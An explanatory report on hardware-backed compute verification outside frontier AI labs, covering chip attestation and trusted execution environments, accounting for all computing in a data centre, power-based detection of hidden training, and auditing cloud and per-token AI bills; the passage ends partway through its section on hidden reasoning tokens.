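# Hardware-backed compute verification outside frontier AI labs: uses, adoption and incentives

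## What hardware-backed compute verification is

Hardware-backed compute verification uses secret keys and security features inside chips to produce evidence of which program a computer ran, how much computing it did, where it was located, and what happened to the data. The evidence is for people who cannot inspect the machine themselves, including nearly everyone who rents computing from a cloud company or sends questions to an AI service.

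Suppose a hospital rents eight AI accelerators for a week to run a language model over patient records. (An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, most often a graphics processor, or GPU.) The machine containing them is in a data centre that hospital staff will never enter. At the end of the week, the provider bills for 1,344 chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. It also assures the hospital that the agreed software ran unaltered, that the machine was in Frankfurt, and that nobody kept the records or trained another model on them. The hospital can look at the model's answers, but to judge the bill and these assurances it has only the provider's word, a contract and perhaps an auditor's certificate.

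The provider here is the prover, the party that makes claims about its computing, and the hospital is the verifier, the party that checks them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same terms for AI developers and the governments that might want to check on them.

### Attestation, step by step

The basic tool is attestation, in which a machine produces a report of its hardware and the firmware and software it loaded, signed with a key held in a chip. (Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's own components.) The technique is not specific to AI. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its examples include a bank's system that refuses to deal with a machine in an unknown state.

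NVIDIA's H100 accelerator is a good example because Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it attests itself. NVIDIA publishes only an outline, so the researchers intercepted traffic between the driver software and the chip and compared it with the company's patents.

Verification starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip. Only a small security processor on the chip can read the key. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to recognise that chip's signatures. The fused key and the circuitry around it are the root of trust, on which every later check depends. Nothing in the system produces evidence about the root of trust itself, so the hospital has to take NVIDIA's word for it.

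As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next by computing its hash before handing over control. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. In the simplest chain that Birkholz and colleagues describe, read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. No layer measures itself, because a tampered layer could then report a false value. The H100 also mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs the reports, so altered firmware would have a different signing key.

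To request a report, the hospital sends the machine a nonce, a random number the hospital has never used before. The chip signs the fingerprints and the nonce together. Without the nonce, a provider could save a good report in January and present it again in June from a machine running something else.

Write *m* for the fingerprints, *n* for the nonce, *k* for the chip's private signing key and *s* = Sign(*k*, *m* ‖ *n*) for the signature over both. The verifier accepts the report only if:

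- *s* is a valid signature under a public key that traces back to the manufacturer's certificate;
- *m* matches a list of approved fingerprints;
- *n* is the number the verifier just sent.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same three checks and adds that a pass is only as trustworthy as the hardware, the list and the manufacturer's attestation service.

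NVIDIA generates a set of approved fingerprints, called reference values, with each build of its driver and firmware and serves them from its own repository. An H100 report holds 64 measurement records. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier first checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches the matching reference files, checks the signatures on those too, and compares the report with them record by record. The chip fails if any record doesn't match.

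NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies the key and publishes the values that count as correct. Attestation therefore moves much of the hospital's trust from the cloud provider to the chip maker, which is an improvement if the two are separate companies that would have to collude to cheat. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security specifications, points out that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, which removes that separation.

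According to the same essay, the last step must be to grant or refuse something based on the result, because a report protects nothing if it only goes into a log nobody reads. The hospital could, for example, encrypt its records and release the decryption key only to a machine whose report passes.

### Trusted execution environments, on processors and on accelerators

A clean report at start-up would be worth little if the provider's staff could read the machine's memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is isolated from the machine's operator and whose contents the chip can attest. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says a TEE must keep its memory out of reach of even the operating system's core, switch off debugging features that would let an outsider watch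 or alter a program, and produce the signed report.

On ordinary processors (CPUs), the main TEEs for cloud use are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both isolate a whole virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The provider can still shut the virtual machine down at any time, because TEEs are designed to protect secrecy and integrity but not availability.

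AI work also runs on accelerators, which need code and data in readable form in their own memory, and the provider controls the link between the CPU and the accelerator. With the H100 generation, NVIDIA added a confidential mode in which the CPU and GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory. Gu and colleagues tested part of this protection by reading all 16 megabytes of the H100's control registers from the host machine, four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. The researchers asked NVIDIA what those fields are for.

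For an AI job, the verifier needs reports from both the CPU and the GPU because the two chips do different work. As Intel (2026) puts it, "A GPU on its own is not a complete TEE". The virtual machine on the CPU holds the patient records before the GPU receives them, configures the GPU and chooses which programs to send it. The GPU's report identifies the GPU's firmware and driver. Intel's sample of a verified GPU report gives the chip model, the driver version, whether secure start-up was on and whether the nonce matched. It has no entry for an AI model, a job or a running time. Any evidence about the hospital's own program is in the CPU's report.

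Two valid reports are not enough if they come from unrelated machines. A provider could pair a genuine virtual machine with a valid report from an H100 in another rack. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a format to prevent this on Microsoft's cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) requires proof that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs belong to one unit before the customer releases any secret. Adding a GPU afterwards invalidates the result, and the whole unit has to attest again. The draft also assumes that the GPUs in a unit do not pass confidential data directly to one another, which is awkward for a large model spread over several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a configuration of NVIDIA's next generation that encrypts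 those direct links, so the draft's assumption may not last.

Customers don't have to run both checks themselves. In the design in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the user checks the CPU side. The CPU side's report covers the virtual machine's image and the containers (packaged programs) it may start. The attested software then checks the GPU, and starts the AI model's serving program only if the GPU passes. The user therefore needs good reason to believe that the attested software checks the GPU properly.

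### Five claims that often run together

People use "attestation" for much more than a signed start-up report. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide page from the research institute RAND, defines it as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. The page then lists Intel's and AMD's TEEs among the products to buy, although start-up reports don't contain fairness scores. The provider makes five claims to the hospital, and they need different evidence.

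**Which program ran.** Plain attestation can show this only in part. The attestation report covers what the machine loaded at launch, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the machine's state may change immediately afterwards. Checking a program's fingerprint also requires a published reference value. NVIDIA publishes these for its drivers, but somebody else has to publish them for the hospital's software. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it leads to an audit or to code that outsiders can read. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a TEE will run whatever code it is given. An AI model's weights (its learned numbers) are stored in a separate file from the program that serves the model, so the program's fingerprint does not establish which version of the weights it loaded unless the measured configuration also identifies that version.

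**How much it computed.** A start-up report doesn't measure how much computation was done. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs. However, these counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence if the owner wants to cheat. Ansari judges that tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research and development. Billing records exist, but they are the provider's own account, which is what the hospital hoped to check. An attested program could count its own work and sign the total. Hours are harder to count than words produced, because many TEEs have no reliable internal clock.

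Reports can carry an identifier unique to a chip or server, but the identifier doesn't show where the machine is, because it stays the same when the machine is moved. Cloud operators check internally that a device is in the data centre where they installed it, but the hospital doesn't see those checks. It gets proof of which chip it used and has to trust the provider about which building the chip was in.

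**What happened to the data.** Unless someone has broken the hardware, the TEE stops the provider's staff from reading the data, but the program inside can read all of it. A program that copies each patient record to an outside log will still pass attestation if its fingerprint is on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the data's owner to be able to audit how the data flows through the attested program. Without that audit, the hospital has to trust whoever runs the model. So this claim depends on the first claim, a review of the code, and some control over what leaves the machine.

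Claims about **what was not done** are the hardest to verify, because a report from one machine is no evidence about the machine beside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem in two. The verifier must establish that declarations of AI chip use are accurate and the declared uses are within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for one part of this, showing that a large enough share of a facility's chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. Cloud companies may want such proof for their own purposes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that they could use it to show that nobody is running an unreported large training job on their chips.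 The hospital's claim that nobody trained on its records can be treated as a claim about data instead, because if the records never left the TEE in readable form, nobody can have trained on them elsewhere.

### Where the idea came from

Early work on verifying AI computing addressed much higher stakes than a hospital's contract. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended secure hardware for accelerators and better measurement of computing, chiefly so that outsiders could test AI developers' claims, but it also mentioned cloud customers who want to be sure a service is not running a weaker model than advertised. Shavit designed a scheme for governments to check companies and each other, with nuclear inspections as the precedent, and wanted it to withstand state hackers. Baker and colleagues deal with thousands of chips running for months and with states determined to hide violations.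 In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a monitoring device with no processor that both sides must trust, since rival states would struggle to agree that any chip is free of hidden flaws. Most other users can accept weaker verification. The hospital stands to lose money and privacy, and its likely opponent is a company that cuts corners but has customers and a reputation to lose. Ansari treats such commercial actors as a separate class of adversary from states. The claims to be checked are often narrower too, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier who only wants to confirm how some computing was used can skip or simplify parts of the full procedure. But a customer, unlike an inspector, usually has no right to enter the building or demand the logs. Its main leverage is to withhold its data or money, so the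 evidence has to come with the service.

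## Accounting for all the computing done in a facility

If a company wants to assure a regulator that nobody trained a large AI model in its 1,000-accelerator data centre in June, it has to explain what all 1,000 accelerators did throughout the month, because a report from one is no evidence about the others.

In compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues describe it, the verifier establishes how much computing the facility did in total, then checks that the amount not used by declared jobs is too small for a large undeclared job.

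Proving that something happened is much easier than proving that it did not. A provider can show that its AI service answered a question with the advertised model, and not a cheaper one, by producing a single workload receipt, a signed record of one computing job. The proof is just as strong if the receipts for all its other jobs are missing. To check that something did not happen, the verifier needs all the records and a way to notice gaps, because a missing receipt might be the one that disproves the claim.

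### One month in a data centre with 1,000 chips

The accounting starts with a register of chips. Suppose a facility has 1,000 chips, each available for all 720 hours of June, which gives 720,000 chip-hours. The company gives the verifier a receipt for every job, and the receipts add up to 684,000 chip-hours. The verifier repeats parts of some randomly chosen jobs to check whether the results match. If they do, 36,000 chip-hours, or 5%, remain unexplained, and the verifier has to consider what someone could have done with them.

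If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the month's 720,000 chip-hours allow at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations (720,000 × 3,600 × 10^15). The unexplained 5% allows at most about 1.3 × 10^23.

EU rules offer two thresholds for comparison. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10^25, the EU may classify it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the 10^25 threshold in April 2026. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission may revise that threshold by delegated act, so an operator should check the current figure before relying on it.

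The unexplained 5% is slightly more than 10^23 and about 1.3% of 10^25. The company can therefore rule out a hidden systemic-risk model in June, but not a hidden general-purpose one. A correct register is enough to rule out the systemic-risk model, without any receipts, because the whole month's capacity is only 26% of 10^25.

| Chips running at peak | Time to reach 10^23 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
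|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the whole facility) | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 300 | 4 days | 13 months |
| 50 (equal to the unexplained 5%) | 23 days | 6 years |
| 4 | 10 months | 79 years |

Training runs commonly achieve about half of the chips' peak speed, so real runs would take roughly twice as long. An operator with 300 chips can rule out a 10^25-operation run within any one year from the number of chips alone. That number is almost useless for ruling out runs above the lower threshold, which four chips could pass within a year.

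Two cautions apply even to the argument from size. Chips do more operations per second with shorter numbers, so the calculation has to use the peak rate for the shortest format that training could use. The EU thresholds also count all the computing that went into a model, wherever it happened, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several facilities, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, might carry out one large training run together. The company can therefore claim only that its building contributed at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations to any model in June.

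### Errors in the register and the receipts

A count of a facility's computing can miss work done on unregistered chips in the building, or on registered chips that the operator has moved elsewhere and reports as idle. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone. The paper recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works. Attestation would also help, since a replica has no manufacturer's key and can't sign a report.

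Receipts are harder, but Baker and colleagues sketch a way for the chips to issue them. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the model and data will be. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data, and the chip signs the result. A limited open-source version of these receipts exists.

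The operator can still delete a signed receipt. As one remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest a counter on each chip that can only go up, perhaps because each step burns a fuse. If a chip signs a count of 412 and the operator hands over 411 receipts, one is missing. The counter only works if the software that issues receipts is always running. Many chips let their owner switch off secure boot, which prevents unapproved system software from starting. The owner could then run jobs that leave no receipt. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a separate tamper-proof processor beside each chip, which could also combine claims from many chips without revealing the details of any job.

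If receipts record trustworthy hours, adding them up is simple. If they record only what a job calculated, the verifier has to convert operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak that the job achieved. Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1% to around 90%, and a wrong guess can cause an error much larger than the 5% remainder. Suppose the company's receipts for inference add up to 5 × 10^23 operations and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, so that those jobs account for about 278,000 chip-hours. If the company's engineers actually reached 60%, the jobs took only 231,000, and the company has 46,000 chip-hours to use in secret. If they reached only 35%, the jobs took 397,000, and an honest company can't explain 119,000 of them. Baker and colleagues would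 have the verifier assume an efficient figure and, if necessary, help the operator reach it, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary data centre. Recording the hours directly is better, though the verifier then has to make sure nobody has sped up the chip's clock.

Some operations also get counted twice, because training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can be quicker than fetching them from memory. The chip does more operations than the model requires, so an honest operator has two totals for the same job. Baker and colleagues keep these totals separate and suggest a cap on the ratio between them.

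An operator could also cheat by submitting one job several times, or by declaring code padded with calculations that it never carried out. The verifier can search for near-identical receipts and require the operator to reuse stored results where that is reasonable. Baker and colleagues think the padded code would be the hardest to catch.

### Re-running a sample

Repeating a whole month's work as a check would take too much computing, so the verifier repeats only part of it. In this partial re-running, the operator first commits to its records by handing over their hashes, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The verifier chooses which pieces to repeat only after receiving the hashes. For a training job, it loads one saved copy of the model, repeats the steps up to the next saved copy and compares the two. For inference, it repeats a sample of the prompts. Cankaya's working draft,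 *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses the same order for records captured by devices on the network cables. The operator keeps the readable records and feeds only the selected ones into a sealed checking environment.

The sample can be small. If false receipts cover 5% of the declared chip-hours, 59 random draws have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of hitting at least one of them. But the verifier has to draw chip-hours rather than receipts, because a sample of 59 receipts would almost always miss a single false receipt for 36,000 chip-hours hidden among 10,000 small genuine ones.

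This arithmetic relies on the weak assumption that repeating a false job always exposes it. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the model with finished values hidden in the training data, so a re-run would reproduce the declared result exactly. An operator could also splice together pieces of different training runs, so that only the rare joins look wrong. Possible defences include using starting values and a data order that are verifiably random, and testing whether each saved model has memorised the data it was most recently trained on. Experiments on these defences have been limited, and Baker and colleagues accept that somebody may find new attacks.

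An honestly reported job can also fail a check, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and sometimes the result. Inference has fairly simple fixes, such as recording the random seeds, repeating whole batches and using integer arithmetic. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the prompts would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them. Access is a bigger problem, because somebody's code and data have to go into a checking environment that both sides trust.

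### Can an electricity meter replace the records?

Every operation uses energy, so metering a facility's power supply might be a way to estimate its total computing without receipts. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing a cheating operator could hide from a perfect meter. They measured how much energy operations use on NVIDIA's A100, an older accelerator, and expressed the hidden computing as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared number format.

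If the verifier has only the meter and a check on the declared format, the bound on hidden work is 1.16 times the chip's capacity. It can exceed the full capacity because hidden work may use a faster format. The bound assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, but in a test the researchers still hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity. They could do so because the energy used per operation varied, from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit operations on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit operations on the most energy-intensive values. Even within one format, it varied by a factor of two. A cheater can run the declared job on values that need less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

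The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, which no currently deployable method can establish. It reaches 0.059 only if the hidden work also resembles two particular pieces of a language model and the chip is never cold. Even that best case exceeds the 5% in the example, and it applies to only one chip. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the bound to a whole facility.

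Electrical measurements are better evidence of what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of one H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work, inference and idling, so that anything else would set off an alarm. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

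However, the verifier makes the reference recordings on the operator's own hardware. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the training in a run where training and inference shared the chip. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no warning. It still flagged training that was run openly, so a test with such training would not have revealed the problem either.

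A single power meter for the whole building may be enough to detect ordinary training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in simulated power data. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the work done per step evaded detection. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small trials, this disguise increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. These results are encouraging for a cheap device, but nobody has yet reported them from a real building.

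### Limiting the connections between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that the verifier needs fewer records. Chips training a model together usually have to exchange large amounts of data after every step, while a chip answering text questions sends out very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a facility into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and outside connections too slow for training across pods. Inspectors would check the network equipment and cameras would monitor it, without anyone having to look at the code.

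In the example, one pod running at peak would take two and a half years to reach 10^25 operations. It would pass 10^23 in nine days, so the limits give no protection at the lower threshold. They could also hinder legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. They would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections. For an operator that mostly serves text models and wants to keep its customers' code private, the limits look more practical than a complete set of receipts.

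### A simulation cluster that did no AI work

A weather service might obtain restricted chips on the condition that it uses them only for forecasting. Its claim is stricter than the data centre's, because even a small AI job would make it false. The service therefore could not leave 5% of its computing unaccounted for and argue that this share is too small to matter.

Baker and colleagues list several options for accounting for computing that isn't AI. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, which avoids the problem but gives up the benefit of the accelerators. The verifier could classify the job by inspecting the code or the way data moves through the machine. Or it could re-run the simulation between two saved states, as with training. The last option suits a weather service well, since its code and data may not be secret and any competent outsider could re-run the simulation.

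Measurements from outside could back this up. The classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) first determines whether a job is AI, then whether it is training or inference. Kimpson cites earlier studies that recognised jobs on scientific computers from their power use, but these assumed that the operator was not hiding anything. His own detector learned a short list of permitted jobs. Scientific clusters often run new programs, and each would set off alarms until somebody recorded it.

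The parties would also have to agree on what counts as AI. A climate simulation may use a small neural network to estimate cloud cover, and a strict ban on AI would forbid that. Accounting for all of a facility's computing is still only a proposal, and Baker and colleagues offer a short list of options for it but no tested procedure.

### A university or national computing centre

These centres are closer to having the records, because they commonly allocate chip-hours to research projects and their scheduling software logs each job. A user misdescribing a project is a more likely cheat than the centre itself, so the centre can do much of the checking for a funder. If the funder suspects the centre, the logs are weaker evidence because the centre can edit them.

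National registers of capacity also exist. In China, operators report every quarter to a system led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters. The reports count every chip at its theoretical peak in one number format, so they show a region's capacity but not the jobs that used it.

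Idle time could be the largest gap in the accounting. If the 1,000 chips were idle for a fifth of their time in June, that is 144,000 chip-hours, enough for 5 × 10^23 operations. The centre needs evidence that the chips did no computing in those hours. Power readings are ambiguous, since the idle A100 in Kimpson and colleagues' tests drew between 63 and 96 watts depending on what it had just been doing. Cutting the power supply to unused chips is cruder but much easier to check.

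A small centre can therefore already make a credible claim about 10^25 FLOP using its register and an inspector's visit. A claim about 10^23 FLOP would need signed receipts with no gaps, which scheduling logs don't provide.

### A cloud with many tenants

A cloud company often has no right to look at what its customers run, and if they use TEEs it may be unable to. But it does know how many chips each customer had and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies use this to report each customer's computing to the US export-control agency or an approved auditor twice a year:

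operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The cloud company would check the total for all jobs against the hours it billed, though this wouldn't show whether the bills were right. If it can't measure utilisation, it can assume a default or, more safely, 100%, which makes the result an upper limit. A customer with 100 chips for the whole of June can't have done more than 2.6 × 10^23 operations on them, whatever program it ran. If every customer is that small, the company can show that no single customer had the capacity for a run of 10^25 operations, without opening customers' files.

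A customer could get round this by opening several accounts or spreading the work over several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald think the companies would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They class these audits as "novel", meaning nobody uses them for export controls yet, and rate their effectiveness as medium.

A single very large customer is harder to deal with, because the upper limit on its computing may be above the threshold. The cloud company then needs receipts from the customer, or has to limit the connections between the customer's chips. Recording the traffic between machines won't help much if the customer encrypts it, and Baker and colleagues point out that confidential computing encrypts this traffic. A cloud company that sells stronger privacy therefore depends more on its customers to produce the evidence.

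Even perfect totals wouldn't show what a customer did with a model. Cankaya argues that figures such as total training computation are too coarse for rules about which models may run and for what purposes, and wants records detailed enough to identify each pass of data through a model. Rival states could reasonably demand such records from each other, but a cloud company that has promised not to inspect its customers' jobs can't provide them. It would have to limit its claim to how much computing each customer could have done.

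## Checking bills for cloud time and AI tokens

A cloud company usually measures the usage it bills for. A hospital that rents eight accelerators for a week can check the hours on its bill, because it knows when the rental started and ended. It can't easily tell whether the chips were the advertised model or whether they ran at full speed. Bills in smaller units are harder to check, because the customer has no count of its own to compare with the seller's. Some cloud services, for example, charge for the processor time and memory a short program uses, and AI services mostly charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

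Checking a bill takes less evidence than accounting for a whole facility, because the customer needs records of only its own jobs. A seller padding a bill would add jobs to the records, rather than leave them out as an operator hiding a training run would.

### Metering inside a TEE

An ordinary operating system counts the processor time each program uses, but the machine's owner controls the operating system and can change the count. In 2011 Vyas Sekar and Petros Maniatis called for "verifiable resource accounting" in the cloud, so that customers could check that their programs had used the resources on the bill and that the use was justified under an agreed policy. Later researchers worked on the first check by moving the meter into a TEE.

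*S-FaaS* (2018) is a design for services that run a customer's short program, called a function, on demand. It uses Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program. The function runs inside the TEE alongside metering code, which tracks time and memory. When the function finishes, the metering code writes a usage record and the TEE signs a hash of it. The record gives time in ticks, along with the number of processor cycles per tick. It gives memory use summed over time, so 200 megabytes held for ten seconds counts the same as 2,000 megabytes held for one.

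Even with an accurate meter, the provider could run the function extra times and charge for every run. S-FaaS therefore has the function produce a short tag, which goes into the signed record. The function's owner can use the tags to check that each record belongs to a valid call.

AccTEE, published in 2019, inserts code into the customer's program to count the instructions it runs, instead of measuring time. That suits billing because a busy machine takes longer to do the same work but runs few extra instructions.

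*VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) observes that customers as well as sellers gain by misstating usage, and it aims to produce a neutral record that either could use to refute the other. It combines hardware and software isolation to protect the meter from both the customer's program and the machine's owner. All three designs meter ordinary processors, so they don't directly help a customer who rents accelerators.

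### Is the rented chip the one advertised?

A provider that rents out whole accelerators by the hour could probably profit most by lying about which chip it is supplying. The risk is greatest on decentralised compute marketplaces, where many independent owners rent out machines to strangers. Akash, one such marketplace, has relied on human auditors to confirm that owners have the hardware they list. According to Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*, this works for a limited number of owners but is hard to scale. The problem becomes more serious when a blockchain pays rewards to owners automatically.

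Akash plans to use attestation of the CPU and GPU instead, with a policy that might require a particular chip model and current firmware. An owner who lists an older A100 as an H100 would fail the check, because the A100 has no H100 certificate. As in the hospital's case, the buyer also needs proof that the CPU and GPU belong together. If reports include a unique chip identifier, the marketplace can also detect when an owner lists one chip twice.

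The work Akash has set out is limited to finding a suitable machine, changing its start-up settings, confirming by hand that attestation works, and documenting the configuration for other owners. The estimated completion date was 30 May 2026. Completing this work would still leave Akash far from verifying every machine on the market. The only GPUs on Akash's list of suitable hardware are NVIDIA's H100 and H200, so owners of older accelerators or gaming cards would still need a human auditor.

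A genuine H100 can also deliver less than the buyer expects, because it overheats, has a fault, or has slow connections to the other chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* argues that the unit in which computing is sold should account for all of these. It also calls for cheap, unpredictable spot checks by independent parties and published coefficients so that outsiders can recalculate the result. More simply, a buyer could run a short benchmark at random times during the rental to detect a slow machine, and rely on attestation to detect a false label.

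### How an AI bill can go wrong

Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Providers commonly hide most of this text but charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens", and gives an example of one request that used 2,624 of them. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. They also cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 model used 111 million tokens on a set of test puzzles, at a cost of $66,772.

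*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons providers keep the reasoning secret: competitors could train their own models on it, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it may contain private information.

Suppose the hospital stops renting chips and sends 100,000 questions in June to an AI service that charges $10 per million output tokens. Each question produces 500 visible tokens and 4,500 hidden ones. The correct bill would be $5,000, excluding the charge for input. The table adds three hypothetical overcounts.

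| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answers | 50 million | $500 |
| Hidden reasoning | 450 million | $4,500 |
| Overcount: visible text split into 10% more tokens | 5 million | $50 |
| Overcount: hidden reasoning padded by half | 225 million | $2,250 |
| Overcount: 5,000 questions charged twice | 25 million | $250 |
| Total billed | 755 million | $7,550 |

There is evidence of wrong bills, though from resellers rather than the companies that develop the models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to ten gateways, services that resell access to several companies' models. They recalculated each gateway's bill for OpenAI's GPT-4o from its published prices and reported token counts. Eight bills matched the recalculated amounts, one was 7.6% too high, and another was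 62.8% too high ($11.09 instead of $6.81).

A customer can repeat this check without any special hardware, but it only tests the arithmetic. One gateway that passed had reported 365,097 output tokens, against 201,060 from OpenAI's own service. The answers may have been longer or the count may have been false, and the price check can't distinguish the two. Services also often give a discount on input they have recently processed and stored. OpenAI's service reported almost half the input as stored, while seven of the ten gateways reported none. A customer can't tell whether those gateways received no discount or kept it for themselves.

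### Visible text

Customers can't tell from the text alone how many tokens a model generated, because the same text can be built from different tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of "Damascus", which could be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"). The provider can report and charge for four tokens when the model generated one. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) describe this as moral hazard, because the provider observes how the model produced the text while the customer sees only what the provider reports.

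They propose a statistical audit. A trusted auditor sends questions to the service and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer it gets back. The estimate requires the model's probabilities for each next token, so the model has to be openly available or the provider has to give the auditor access. The auditor then updates a running score:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + *λE*ᵢ), starting from *M*₀ = 1

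Here *E*ᵢ is the reported count minus the estimate for answer *i*, and *λ* is the weight the auditor gives to each piece of evidence. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and the score does not tend to grow. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, because an honest provider's score has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so. The hospital's bill overstates each answer by 50 tokens. With *λ* = 0.01 and accurate estimates, the score grows by half with each answer and passes 20 at the eighth. In experiments by Artola Velasco and colleagues, the audit detected several kinds of misreporting within about 70 answers.

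Hoque and colleagues found two ways round the audit. On real reasoning text, the estimates were usually too high, so an honest provider's score drifted downwards. A provider could therefore add 2,000 tokens to every other answer without detection. A provider can also lower its score on purpose by under-reporting tokens in most answers. The researchers added 10,000 tokens to every tenth answer and took 41 off each of the others. Over 1,000 answers, the bill was 50.85% too high and the audit raised no alarm.

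This trick works because the score multiplies the errors while the bill adds them. With a weight *λ* of 0.01, one large overcount multiplies the score by 101, but nine small undercounts each multiply it by 0.59, which together more than cancels the increase. A weight of 0.0001 would catch the trick within 50 answers if the estimates were unbiased. But that weight would need about 600 answers to catch the overcount in the hospital's bill, so an auditor would have to run several weights side by side.

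Charging per character instead of per token would be simpler. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* proves that this is the only fair pricing scheme that removes the provider's incentive to report splitting the text into more tokens than it did. The hospital can count the characters itself without knowing how the model divided them.

If the service keeps charging by the token, an attested counter would also work. Hoque and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a small TEE that counts the tokens as it turns them into text, then signs a receipt tying that count to the request.

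### Hidden reasoning

Most of the hospital's bill is for text it never sees. Charging per character would not prevent overcharging for that text, because the provider could invent characters as easily as tokens.

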